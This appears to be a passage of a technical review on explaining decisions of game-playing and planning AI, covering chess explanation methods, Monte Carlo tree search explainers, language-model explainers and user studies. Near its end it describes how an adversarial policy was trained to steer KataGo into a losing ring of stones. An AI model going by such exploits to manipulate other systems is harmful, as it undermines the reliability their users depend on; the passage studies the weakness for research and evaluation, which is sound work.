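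Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled chess players to compare explanations from BinProp and from direct prompting, without telling them which was which. The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 judgements, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. Since the interval includes 50%, this is weak evidence of a preference. The players often disagreed, and two who judged the same question made the same choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On questions where everyone agreed, the players preferred BinProp in 74.6% of judgements, but only 71 judgements remained and the interval ran from 48.4% to 94.7%. The study measured which explanations experts preferred, and these may differ from the ones that help weaker players improve.

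Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well the ideas separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". The method gives no evidence on whether they do. Stockfish generates the continuations specially for the explanation, and the motifs come from language models. A motif can be true after every good continuation and false after every bad one without playing any role in the engine's evaluation.

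### QUEEN: prose built from candidate moves

QUEEN, the chess-playing language model of Bhaskar and colleagues, writes several paragraphs that combine lines of play with general ideas. A network from Leela Chess Zero reads the board, and a small language model receives that network's internal representations and writes the text. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the first example explanations. After that, the model improved on its own explanations in seven rounds:

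1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves.
2. It analyses the position after each of the three as if it were new. If one of these analyses recommends a serious mistake, the procedure moves down to that position and starts again.
3. The best candidate is the one whose resulting position has the lowest evaluation for the opponent.
4. A second language model merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, with instructions to add no chess content of its own.
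5. If the new line of play is better than the model's original one, the explanation becomes training material for the next round.

The contrast between the recommended move and its rivals therefore comes from an actual but very small comparison, made during training rather than when the finished model explains a move.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a variant that needs no example explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its first examples come from small alpha-beta searches, described using templates. A tree of only good moves would not teach the model how to reject a bad one, so they added tempting alternatives from a version of Maia that imitates fairly weak players. They checked each continuation with a Stockfish search of 1,000 positions. A description includes the claim that one line is better than another only if the tree contains enough of the alternatives to support it, and the claim applies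 only to that tree.

A published example of QUEEN's output recommends moving the queen to c2 and rejects an immediate pawn push to e4. After the push and an exchange of pawns, Black's knight jumps to g4 and attacks a bishop. But White makes the same push two moves later in the recommended line, and the knight could jump to g4 then too. QUEEN's text does not explain why this would be less of a problem. The variant's explanation of the same position gives a reason for a similar line. Black's bishop is on d6 by then, so White can answer the knight move by pushing the pawn to e5, where it attacks the bishop. QUEEN's text also describes a black knight on f8 as standing on its starting square, although knights start on b8 and g8.

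The tests covered three things:

- *Playing strength.* From 32 games against eight chess engines, Bhaskar and colleagues estimate a rating of 2697 on the scale of the chess site Lichess. The median grandmaster there has 2730.
- *Lines of play.* QUEEN's predicted line contained no serious mistake in 68.8% of 1,000 puzzles and 66.6% of 1,000 positions from ordinary games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the other models, managed 66.9% and 63.0%.
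- *Coherence.* GPT-5.6 Sol graded the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN got 3.51 for the moves it discussed, 2.76 for its use of chess concepts and 4.45 for fluency.

The grade for concepts bears most directly on feature explanations. The judge was told to give a 3 to an explanation that holds up overall but contains serious errors about motifs or patterns, and QUEEN's average is slightly below that. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suspect that invented motifs survive when the second model merges the analyses. The grades need some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol also graded its own explanations and gave them the highest mark for concepts, 3.61. No human readers took part, so there is no evidence on whether players understand these explanations or learn from them.

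### When the contrast is not the reason

An engine could reject the queen promotion without finding the stalemate. Only four pieces remain on the board, so an engine with endgame tables can look up that promoting to a queen draws and promoting to a rook wins, and search no further. Promoting to a queen is still a mistake because it allows the stalemate, but an explanation that cites the stalemate would be unfaithful to this engine, which didn't use that line to choose its move.

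We need to explain both why a queen only draws and why the engine promoted to a rook. On the causal account Lipton uses in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), causes explain their effects but not the reverse, so a star's speed explains the red-shift of its light. Similarly, the stalemate explains why the table contains "draw", and that entry explains why the engine rejected the queen, but not why the queen draws. The stalemate is a distant cause of the engine's choice, since whoever computed the table worked backwards from endings like this one, but the engine's own search did not include it.

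Press and Golubev apply BinProp to AlphaGo's celebrated move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Another program, KataGo, supplies the continuations and the three alternative moves, and BinProp finds motifs that hold only after AlphaGo's move. These motifs may well be true of the position, but they can't be evidence of why AlphaGo chose the move, because nothing from AlphaGo's search went into them.

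Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN simply copies the move preferred by the Leela network and attaches reasons afterwards. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of 1,000 positions that had at least five nearly equal moves. This rules out exact copying, but it does not show that the written reasons influenced the move, because the model could choose its own move and still make up the reasons. A more direct test would be to change the reasons in the text and see whether the move changes too.

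A learner may not mind any of this, since somebody who wants to play better endgames can use the stalemate pattern but has no use for a table entry. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* goes further and argues that the foil should represent the learner's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in it. If a learner wants to promote to a queen, that move is then the right foil, even if the program barely considered it. The Maia moves in the variant of QUEEN serve a similar purpose, since they are mistakes that a person might make.

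This defence is good, but it depends on the contrast being true, which a learner cannot always judge. Anyone who knows the rules can check the stalemate line, but a claim that one move leads to "more active pieces" is much harder to check, and QUEEN's marks for chess concepts suggest that such claims are often wrong in fluent text.

The defence is also of little help to a developer looking for an error, or to a user deciding whether to trust the program's next move. An engine that found the stalemate by searching and one that looked up the result make the same move here. With several more pawns on the board, the tables would no longer cover the position, and a user who believed that the second engine had found the stalemate by searching might expect too much of it.

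Careful wording helps separate claims about the position from claims about the program, which need different evidence. A reader can test "A queen would allow stalemate" on a board, but "The program promoted to a rook to avoid stalemate" needs support from a record of the search.

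## Answering questions from a recorded tree

A contrastive question often concerns a move that the search barely explored. The chosen move may have 640 visits and the foil, C, only four. A tool answering "why not C?" can report those four visits as limited evidence or search C further before answering.

### Searching again after the question

Baier and Kaisers built the further search into their tool as the command *think about*, because luck can skew the original search. If a good move's first few simulations go badly by chance while a rival's go well, the selection rule may favour the rival for a long time. A user who suspects this names the neglected move, and the program runs extra simulations of it. The tool then shows the principal variations from the original and extended searches, reports whether the preferred move has changed, and compares the two moves much as the *why not* command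 does.

Extra search of this kind, done after the decision because of a question, is a re-search. Suppose the program ran 800 simulations and played A, which has 640 visits and a value estimate of 0.30. C has four visits and an average of −0.10. A user asks about C, the program runs 600 more simulations through it, and they show that the reply C3 wins a piece. C's estimate falls to −0.40. There are now two true answers to "why not C?":

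- *What the search had found when the program chose.* C had poor results in four simulations, and A had good results in 640.
- *What further search finds.* C loses a piece to C3.

Most users will prefer the answer about C3. But if none of the original four simulations reached C3, the explanation "The program did not play C because it loses a piece" is unfaithful, because the program found that reply only after choosing A.

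The difference is easier to see when the re-search contradicts the choice. If C's estimate climbs to 0.45, the program would now play C. The extra simulations suggest that A was a mistake, but explaining why the program made it requires the original record. That record shows that C got four simulations, and the stored prior and values help show whether a low prior or bad early results kept the number down.

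An explanation should therefore make clear which answer it gives, and it can easily give both: "When the program chose A, it had tried C only four times. In 600 further simulations, C lost a piece to C3." A developer looking for the cause of a bad move needs the first sentence, while someone who can still change the decision needs the second. Baier and Kaisers give good sample wording for reporting limited evidence, in which the program states that it examined one move less than another because it looked less promising, and that its judgement of that move is less certain.

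Asking about many moves can also mislead a user, because the highest of many averages tends to be too high. With 600 simulations on each move and the scatter of 0.5 used earlier, a user who asks about 30 equally good moves will probably find one that looks about 0.04 better than it is. If a user asks about many moves and finds one that scores slightly higher than the program's choice, that is weak evidence that the program chose badly.

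Two other commands in the tool change the assumptions of the search. With *expect response*, the user specifies how the opponent will answer a certain move, and the program repeats the whole search assuming that reply. This saves time when the user already knows the refutation. With *search together*, the program pauses at a position it has visited often and prompts the user for a move. In the published version, the user's input is a fixed rule that the search cannot overturn. A user who names the wrong reply can therefore hide the opponent's best one, so the explanation holds only if the user was right.

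### Checking bus plans with temporal logic

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes an explainer that answers some questions from the recorded tree and others by searching again. It is built for paratransit, a transport service in which passengers request trips and share vehicles. When a request arrives, Monte Carlo tree search assigns it to a vehicle, so with three vehicles there are at most three moves at the root. No vehicle may exceed its capacity, and no passenger may spend more than a set time on board. Among the plans that obey these rules, the search prefers those that serve more requests and keep closer to the requested times.

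The explainer is meant for dispatchers who know the routes but not the algorithm. It translates their questions into computation tree logic (CTL), a language that computer scientists use to state what must hold across a system's possible futures. A CTL formula combines a letter for branches with a letter for time. A means every branch and E at least one. X means the next state, F some later state and G all states from now on. The requirement that a passenger must never arrive too late becomes

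$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

where $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated time, $t_d$ the requested drop-off time and $t_a$ the allowed margin.

The explainer tests the formula at each node of the search tree. Where the formula fails, it records by how much, for instance how many minutes late the passenger would be. It then counts the failures, works out their average and range, and inserts the numbers into a prepared text. Users can ask three types of question:

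| Type | Example | How the explainer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Will the passenger arrive too late? | It checks the plan the program recommends |
| Contrastive | Why not this other vehicle? | It checks the other plan for broken rules, then compares efficiency |
| With tree expansion | Can you tell me more about this other vehicle? | It runs a new search from that choice, then checks the new tree |

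The logic makes these answers look more certain than they are. $AG$ normally covers every possible future of a system, but here it covers only the futures in the search tree. With three vehicles, a single sequence of five further requests allows up to $3^5 = 243$ assignments, and the explainer's sample answer is based on about 150 simulated futures. If the search finds a late arrival, the planner's model definitely contains one, but finding none is much weaker evidence. Even if 150 independent random futures included no late arrival, the chance of one in any given future could still be about 2%. Futures from one tree are even weaker evidence, because they share their early steps and come mostly from the moves the search selects most often.

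Small differences in the formula matter too. In their introduction, An and colleagues translate "will the passenger be dropped off too late?" as $AG\,(t_{\text{est}} > t_{\text{allowed}})$, which is true only if the passenger is late in every future. Elsewhere they use $\le$ instead of $>$, which makes the formula false if the passenger is late in any future. Both formulas are false for a plan with a 10% share of late arrivals, but "not always late" and "not always on time" would give a dispatcher very different impressions.

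The sample answer to this question describes a possible delay because the vehicle makes four other stops first. The delay occurs about 10% of the time and ranges from 19 to 27 minutes, with an average of 23. That average covers only the late cases. If the other 90% of cases have no delay, the average over all cases is 2.3 minutes.

The 10% is a share of the nodes in the tree, not a probability, so it partly measures how much the search explored bad options. Suppose the passenger will be late only if the planner later sends the same vehicle to another request. The search explores this option, scores it poorly and gives it 15 of the 150 nodes. The explainer reports 10%, but the real risk may be close to zero, because the planner makes the later choice itself and would probably avoid this option.

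The appendix to *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* marks which parts of an answer come from the tree. The simulation count, 150, is a variable, but the phrases "this thorough exploration" and "extensive set" of scenarios are fixed text and would appear even after 15 simulations.

In the contrastive sample, the recommended vehicle scores 192 and the alternative 35, with improvements of more than 400% in service and 450% in punctuality. The answer omits the number of simulations behind each score. If the alternative had only a few simulations, its score of 35 is as unreliable as the four-visit average for C. It also omits the starting rates, so an improvement of 400% could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

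The sample answer for tree expansion is clearer about where its evidence came from. It states that the program examined 74 new situations and still found the alternative worse, because the passenger would arrive about 33 minutes early in 84% of them, so a reader can tell that this evidence came after the decision. The claim that the search "hadn't considered" these situations before is less well supported, because the published procedure starts an empty tree and never compares it with the old one. The answer also gives no matching figure for the recommended vehicle, so a reader can't tell whether early arrival is a problem with only the alternative or with both plans.

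### What 82 participants rated

An and colleagues recruited 82 people through a mass email network and an institute's Slack. About 73% of them were unfamiliar with paratransit, and 40% knew nothing about Monte Carlo tree search. Each participant saw five routing scenarios with the planner's decision and three kinds of explanation. The first was a map of vehicles and passengers that marked any broken rules, much like an ordinary dispatch screen. The second was a picture of the search tree with its states, actions and scores. The third was the new explainer, which let participants pick as many prepared questions as they liked.

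Participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether they understood the explanation and whether it was satisfying, seemed complete, and helped them assess the planner's reliability. The text explanations scored higher than both alternatives on all four measures in every scenario. Their advantage was larger among people who did not know the algorithm, but those who did also preferred the text to the tree.

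This is good evidence that people would rather read a few sentences than inspect a raw tree. But participants rated whether the explanation *seemed* complete, so their ratings are not evidence that it was. They had no practical way to check whether the 10% was a probability or how many simulations the rejected vehicle had received. A better test would have been to show some participants a faulty recommendation and see whether the explanation helped them reject it.

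Participants also rated the answers to each type of question:

| Type of question | Has sufficient detail | Contains irrelevant details | Shows how accurate the planner is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4.33 | 2.40 | 3.96 |
| Contrastive | 4.28 | 2.50 | 3.98 |
| With tree expansion | 4.35 | 2.64 | 4.08 |

Contrastive answers scored highest for sufficient detail in the first three scenarios but lowest of the three types overall, although An and colleagues write that they had the most sufficient detail. The standard deviations are around 1, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. The participants' choice of questions is more informative. They mostly asked factual questions in the simpler scenarios, and asked many more contrastive ones, about the rejected options, when there were more vehicles and the decisions were harder.

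### Handing the questions to a language model

Prepared questions are safe but limit what users can ask. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) let users type any question. A language model assigns each question about a particular decision to one of 26 types, then writes a logical statement based on examples for that type. Ordinary code evaluates the statement on the tree. Depending on the question, this can mean reading a number from a single node, averaging over many nodes, or comparing two branches using CTL. For general questions about paratransit or the algorithm, the system retrieves passages from a 3,000-word knowledge base. A language model then turns the results into an answer.

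This division of labour is sensible, because the language model never has to calculate anything from the tree. To test it, An and colleagues wrote 620 questions with reference answers and ran each three times. They scored the outputs with FactCC, a trained classifier that checks whether a text is consistent with its source, and BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text. On the first attempt the results were:

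| Language model | FactCC, model alone | FactCC, full system | BERTScore, model alone | BERTScore, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 25.8% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 86.5% |
| GPT | 42.3% | 72.1% | 40.0% | 88.5% |

The gains are large, but the short paper does not specify how much of the search tree the models received when working alone. If they did not have the relevant numbers, they could hardly have answered correctly. Even the full system failed the consistency check on more than a quarter of first attempts, although code had already computed the evidence. FactCC makes mistakes, so some of the answers it rejected may have been correct, and no human readers rated them.

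Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, want to remove the logic as well. They object that in systems like these, including a related one called *LogiEx*, experts have to rewrite question types, formulas and scoring functions even after a small change to the planning problem. Their own system has five parts:

1. The planner saves its tree, with visit counts, value estimates and the available actions.
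2. A language model, Llama 3.3, extracts the question's type and the state, action or path it refers to.
3. A detector decides whether the tree holds enough evidence for an answer.
4. If not, the planner runs more simulations from the node in question.
5. The language model writes an explanation from the statistics.

The detector is the most useful idea here because it could stop the system from writing a fluent answer based on only four visits, but the current version is a set of rules with a human in the loop.

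Lu and colleagues tested the system on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an agent tries to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes. They wrote 21 questions and paired each with a saved tree.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of question | 18 of 21 |
| Identify the state | 20 of 21 |
| Identify the action | 15 of 21 |
| Identify the path | 19 of 21 |
| Decide whether the tree holds enough evidence | 21 of 21 |

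The detector's perfect score is weak evidence of how well an automatic one would perform. Lu and colleagues did not test the extra search separately because, they reasoned, the extracted question and the detector's output already determine where it starts. But the extractor got the action wrong in six of 21 cases. If that happened with a question that needed the extra search, the planner would examine the wrong action, and the user would get well-supported information about an action they hadn't asked about.

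They also checked whether each explanation mentioned the agent's chosen action, the risk, and the action the user had asked about. Their text and table both report that 19 of 21 explanations mentioned the risk, but the other counts differ. For the agent's action, the text gives 15 and the table gives 16 of 21. For the user's action, the text gives 16 of the 18 relevant explanations and the table gives 19 of 19. The 15 may have been copied by mistake from the number of explanations that passed every check. With only 21 questions, these differences do not change the overall picture. A more serious limitation is that an explanation can pass by mentioning the right items even if what it claims about them is false.

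### One printed answer

The explanation that Lu and colleagues print as an example shows how much such a check can miss. The question is why the agent chose Left in state 6. According to the answer, Left had the highest average value of all possible actions, and the agent rejected Down and Right because of their high risk and lower values. A list of data follows. Together, the two parts contain these figures:

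| Action | Average value | Risk in the argument | Risk in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | none given | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Up | none given | none given | none given |

The answer gives two different risks for Down a few lines apart. If 34.1% were right, Down would be much safer than Left, and the argument from risk would support the rejected move. The answer ends by calling Left's risk "relatively lower", although 58.4% is only 1.6 points below Right's, and the list labels all three actions as high risk. The answer omits Up, so it doesn't support its claim about "all possible actions". It gives a visit count only for Left (363), so a reader can't judge whether the gap of 0.028 between Left and Right means anything.

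The rules of the game help to settle this. On FrozenLake's usual slippery ice, the agent moves in the chosen direction one time in three and slips to each side one time in three. On the standard map of four by four squares, state 6 has a hole to its left, a hole to its right, and safe ice above and below. If Lu and colleagues used that map, the chances for the next step are:

| Action | Falls into a hole | Ends up above | Ends up below |
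|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Right | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Down | 2/3 | none | 1/3 |
| Up | 2/3 | 1/3 | none |

Down leads straight into a hole two times in three, so 34.1% is almost certainly not the share of its simulations that end in one. Left and Right are exactly equally good. The answer shows differences between them only because the search samples randomly and explores moves unevenly, so its stated reason for rejecting Right explains only noise. The real reason for the choice is that the ice makes the agent slip sideways, which makes it safer to walk towards one of the holes than between them. The answer mentions the slippery ice but doesn't explain this effect.

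Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for its length and for leaving out available actions, but don't comment on the contradictory risks. The answer names Left and the state and discusses risk, so it would presumably pass all three of their checks. Templates have their own faults, as the "thorough exploration" of the bus planner shows, but a template that inserts one stored number in two places can't produce two different numbers. A language-model system could get similar protection if code inserted every figure, or checked every figure in the finished text against the tree.

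### Cutting a tree down to size

A language model or a human reader could also work from a smaller tree. Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, look for branches that can go without losing much information about where the search spent its effort. They measure that information with entropy, which is zero when all visits go to one move and highest when the visits are evenly spread. If $p_j$ is the share of a node's visits that go to child $j$, the entropy of the tree below the node is

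$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j + \sum_j p_j H_j$$

The first sum covers the node's own choice. The second adds the entropy $H_j$ of each child's subtree, weighted by that child's share of visits. The program can update these numbers as it backs up each simulation, because only the nodes on the path to the root change.

Bustin and Goldman then try to maximise

$$H - \beta \cdot \log_2 |A| \cdot (\text{number of nodes})$$

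where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $\beta$ sets the price of each node. At the highest price they consider, the score of the full tree is exactly zero.

A small example shows one step. Suppose A, B and C have 600, 190 and 10 visits, and ignore everything below them. The shares are 0.75, 0.2375 and 0.0125, and the entropy is 0.883 bits. When the program removes a child with share $p$ and nothing below it, the entropy becomes

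$$H_{\text{new}} = H + \frac{p\,H - H_b(p)}{1-p}$$

where $H_b(p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. For C, $H_b(0.0125)$ is 0.097, so

$$H_{\text{new}} = 0.883 + \frac{0.0125 \cdot 0.883 - 0.097}{0.9875} \approx 0.796$$

The new shares, 600/790 and 190/790, give the same result directly. Removing C loses 0.087 bits. The tree has four nodes, counting the root, and at half the maximum penalty each node adds a penalty of $0.883/8 \approx 0.110$ bits. Removing C avoids that penalty, which is larger than the loss, so C is removed.

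That is reasonable for an overview, but users also ask about moves like C. The criterion does not protect the chosen move either. If A, B and C had 720, 40 and 40 visits, removing A would raise the entropy from 0.57 bits to 1, because the remaining visits are evenly split. The best cut by this measure would therefore remove the move the program is about to play. In a full tree, the chosen move usually has a large subtree whose entropy counts in favour of keeping it, but its many nodes count against it. A tool that uses this method for contrastive questions should therefore exempt the chosen move and the foil from removal.

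Finding the best combination of cuts is impractical, since the number of possible sets of nodes doubles with each extra node. Bustin and Goldman used four quicker procedures. One works down from the root, making the best cuts at each node. The others first rank possible cuts across the whole tree and differ in when they accept one. Bustin and Goldman tested all four on a simulated car with seven possible actions, on a curved highway and at a ramp merge, with 100 simulations per decision. They compared the reduced trees on properties such as size and depth, which don't show whether a driver or an engineer could learn anything from the trees.

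They also suggest turning entropy directly into sentences. If the chosen action has lower entropy than its rivals, after adjusting for depth, the program could report more confidence in its later choices, and if the entropy is higher, it could report that the action "opens many possibilities". Entropy alone doesn't justify either statement, because visits can be evenly spread over several excellent continuations or several hopeless ones, and a strong prior can concentrate them on one continuation before the search has gathered much evidence. A more promising proposal is for the program to compare its new tree with the matching branch of the previous one after each action, and report when events have departed from what the earlier search predicted.

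### What readers noticed in SameGame

A study of the puzzle SameGame suggests which information people find useful. The player removes groups of adjacent blocks of the same colour, and a group of $n$ blocks scores $(n-2)^2$ points, so building large groups is better. In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) used Monte Carlo tree search to recommend moves and wrote nine types of explanation. Each type used search statistics, features of the board, or both, and described the move alone, the move and its alternatives, or the expected line of play.

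A typical statistical explanation is that the program recommends a move because its best score was 1,481 and the program evaluated it 3,307,849 times. One based on the board states that the move leaves larger groups than its rivals do. Each type came with a "why" and a "why not" explanation, which participants rated together. The 22 respondents were mostly experts in AI (82%) and new to SameGame (77%). On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated usefulness as follows:

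| What the explanation covers | Statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| The move and its rivals | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| The expected line | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

Even a group of mostly AI experts found bare statistics unhelpful. The averages have a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference between 4.00 and 3.86 is too small to matter, but the one between 2.05 and 3.59 is substantial. However, each type of explanation appeared on a different board, taken from the start, middle or end of one of three games, so some of the difference may come from the boards. We also can't tell from the combined ratings whether the "why not" explanations were worse. Sironi and colleagues think they may be, because the search may not visit rejected moves often enough, and recommend testing them separately.

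Sironi and colleagues also included one deliberately deceptive explanation, written by hand. It gave negative reasons for the recommended move and positive reasons for the rejected one. Respondents still rated it 3.55 for understandability and 3.45 for usefulness. Its usefulness rating was higher than those of four of the nine honest types, including all three that used only statistics. The researchers suspect that its length made it look complete and distracted people from checking the reasons against the board. This was a single example with 22 readers, but it is a reason for caution about any study that relies on ratings, including the one with the bus planner. A simple program that checked whether each reason favoured the recommended move would have caught the deception.

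## What the tree shows and hides about learned judgements

A check of that kind compares an explanation with the program's evaluations, but doesn't test the evaluations themselves, which usually come from a neural network. If a line ends in a position that the network scores at +0.62, the search uses that score, but the tree doesn't show whether it came from a safe king, a passed pawn or a pattern that happened to go with winning in the training games. The tree doesn't show the reasons for the priors either. Even a log of every simulation would show only how the program combined these judgements, not why it made them.

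How much damage this does depends on whether a wrong judgement leaves a visible contradiction in the tree. Wrong judgements left such contradictions in one strategy game but mostly didn't in Go.

### Impossible futures in a strategy game

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent for Tug of War, a game the researchers built on the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player picks a lane and spends money on buildings there. The buildings produce three types of soldier, which march and fight without further orders. Each type beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying one enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

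A chess program knows the rules exactly, but this agent had to learn what its actions lead to. It builds its tree from three learned components:

- a *transition model*, which predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later from both players' purchases;
- an *action ranker*, which picks the purchases worth considering;
- an *evaluation*, which estimates the chance of winning from a state.

A player may have from tens to tens of thousands of possible purchases. At the root, the agent keeps 20 of its own and 10 of the opponent's. One step later, it keeps five of its own and three of the opponent's for each predicted state. A full tree has $20 \cdot 10 = 200$ predicted states after one step and $200 \cdot 5 \cdot 3 = 3{,}000$ after two. The agent evaluates the states after the second step and chooses its purchase by minimax.

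The display opens with the principal variation alone, and the user can then unfold the next-best action at any point. Five people used it to look for faults, three of them the system's main developers and two the designers of the agent. They took 13 games that the agent had lost and spent about four hours on them in total. Early decisions turned out to be useless for this, because almost every action had the same estimated chance of winning. The team got further with decisions just before a sudden drop in that estimate, or where the 20 root actions differed widely. They found these predictions, among others:

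| Prediction in the tree | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| A badly damaged base has more health one round later | Bases cannot regain health |
| The enemy has two immortals (a type of soldier) in a lane | The enemy has no building that produces them |
| Two different pairs of purchases in the top lane lead to different numbers of marines in the bottom lane | Purchases in one lane do not affect the other |
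| The agent's base has almost no health left, yet the game goes on and the agent may still win | The game should be over |
| Two nearly identical lines end in wins at different enemy bases | Not impossible, but hard to believe |

The fourth error can directly affect the choice of move, because the agent passes the value of an impossible state back up to the root and may prefer a line in which it has already lost.

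The team also wrote a script that searched every tree from six lost games for bases that regain health. In four of the six, the agent had predicted such a recovery shortly before it lost. Lam and colleagues do not give this count for games the agent won, so it is unclear whether the error is more common before defeats. They also did not correct a prediction to see whether the agent then chose differently. The study shows that people who know a system well can find real faults in its learned model by reading its trees, but it does not show whether those faults lost the games.

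### What the tree certifies

Lam and colleagues call the search tree "a sound certificate of the decision", which is right in a narrow sense. Anyone with the tree can repeat the minimax calculation and confirm that the chosen action has the best value. This proves that the action is best if the predicted states and their evaluations are correct and no omitted action matters.

The tree does not show whether any of those conditions holds. If the agent has 10,000 possible purchases, 9,980 of them never appear at the root. A developer reading the tree can notice that an action in it was misjudged, but not that a better one is missing. The same network supplies the ranking and the evaluations, so if it undervalues a strategy, the search may omit that strategy in one part of the tree and score it too low in another.

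They also argue that an agent with perfectly learned components would play perfectly, so any bad move must come from a learning error. That is too strong for Tug of War, because both players commit their money before a round begins. In rock-paper-scissors, minimax rates all three choices as losses because it lets the opponent respond to a choice that the opponent cannot see. An agent with flawless predictions would then pick one by its tie-breaking rule, and an opponent could learn to beat it, whereas the best strategy is to choose at random. The problem is less extreme in Tug of War, where buildings accumulate over many rounds, but it still applies. The transition model also predicts a single outcome for fights that are partly random, so training could not make it exact.

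### Turning common sense into database queries

Reading trees by hand is slow. In a follow-up, *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) adapted CheckList, an existing method for testing language software. They stored the agent's trees in a database and let users write rules that a sensible prediction should never break. A static rule concerns one state, such as a rule that there can be no immortals without a building for them. A transition rule compares a state with the next one, such as a rule that no base regains health. A symmetry rule requires that swapping the two lanes, or the two players, swaps the prediction in the same way. Testing symmetry requires running the network again on the swapped states, so the recorded tree is not enough.

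The developers first tried it on one lost game with 29 decisions, played by an agent that wins 80% to 90% of its games. The enemy's top base regained health in 26,540 of 103,520 predicted transitions (about 26%), and this happened in all but the first two decisions. The agent's own top base regained health 2,403 times. Immortals appeared without a building 663 times, 611 of them in the tree for the last decision before the defeat. Banelings, which are cheaper and which the agent bought more often, appeared without a building only twice. The developers suspect that the agent had seen too few immortals in training.

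These counts are weak evidence of how much harm the errors did. The published rule for the enemy's base excludes increases of five points or less, but a base has 2,000 points, so a rise of 0.3% counts. The totals are also slightly suspect. The paper gives a maximum of 1,227 transitions per tree, so 29 trees could hold only 35,583. It gives 3,680 as the number of states in a tree, but that figure would fit the total much better if it were the number of transitions.

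Seven graduate students then used the system for two hours each, including a 30-minute tutorial, and wrote 126 rules. They had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. The researchers judged 98 of the rules sound, meaning that any violation is a real error, and judged that 12 described what usually happens, so a violation is worth checking. The other 16 rested on misunderstandings of the game. Of the 110 useful rules, 61 concerned cause and effect, such as a base losing health when no enemy could have attacked it, and about two thirds were not adapted from the examples the students had been given. Newcomers can evidently write good tests quickly, but the study had no comparison group and did not retrain the agent, so it does not measure how much such tests improve a program.

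The method depends on states that people can read. Lam and colleagues exclude programs such as MuZero, which search through internal codes that a network produces. A reader of MuZero's tree could see every visit count and value but could not check the health of a base.

### When every branch repeats the error

A Go program has the rules built in, so every position in its tree is legal and readable. Any error must be in the priors and evaluations, but a reader can rarely tell from a single number between −1 and 1 that an evaluation is wrong.

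Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, but it steers KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe and eventually loses. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

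Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's predicted chance of winning these games typically stayed above 99% until late, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, adds that KataGo passes up many chances to save the ring while its predicted chance of winning stays high.

The search did not correct the mistake because the ring is on the board in nearly every position it examines, so the network repeats the same error and averaging cannot remove it. Suppose 99% of the simulations end in positions that the network scores at +0.98, and 1% go far enough to reach the capture and return −1. The average is $0.99 \cdot 0.98 - 0.01 \approx 0.96$, which still means a 98% chance of winning. With ten million simulations and the scatter of 0.5 used earlier, the standard error would be about 0.00016. A display that turned visit counts into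 confidence intervals would show a very narrow interval around 0.96, even though the position is lost.

The other kinds of explanation would have been no more helpful. A principal variation would have ended in a position with the ring intact and an excellent score. If someone had asked why KataGo did not rescue the ring, a comparison of the rescuing move with the move it played would probably have shown two comfortable wins, with more visits to the move it played.

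Extra search after the question sometimes reveals the mistake. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. The team later examined six more in which the capture was only three moves away. They then gave KataGo more time:

| Visits | Correct move, ten positions | Correct move, six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
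| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo needed between 1 and 2.5 million visits to avoid the last of the short traps. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. Its opponent in those games had been trained more thoroughly and seems to have learned to set traps further ahead. In samples of 25 games each, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after the last chance to win when KataGo used ten million visits, compared with 6.4 in games with little search. A longer search is therefore good evidence of an error when it overturns a choice, but when it confirms one, it may only have repeated the same misjudgement.

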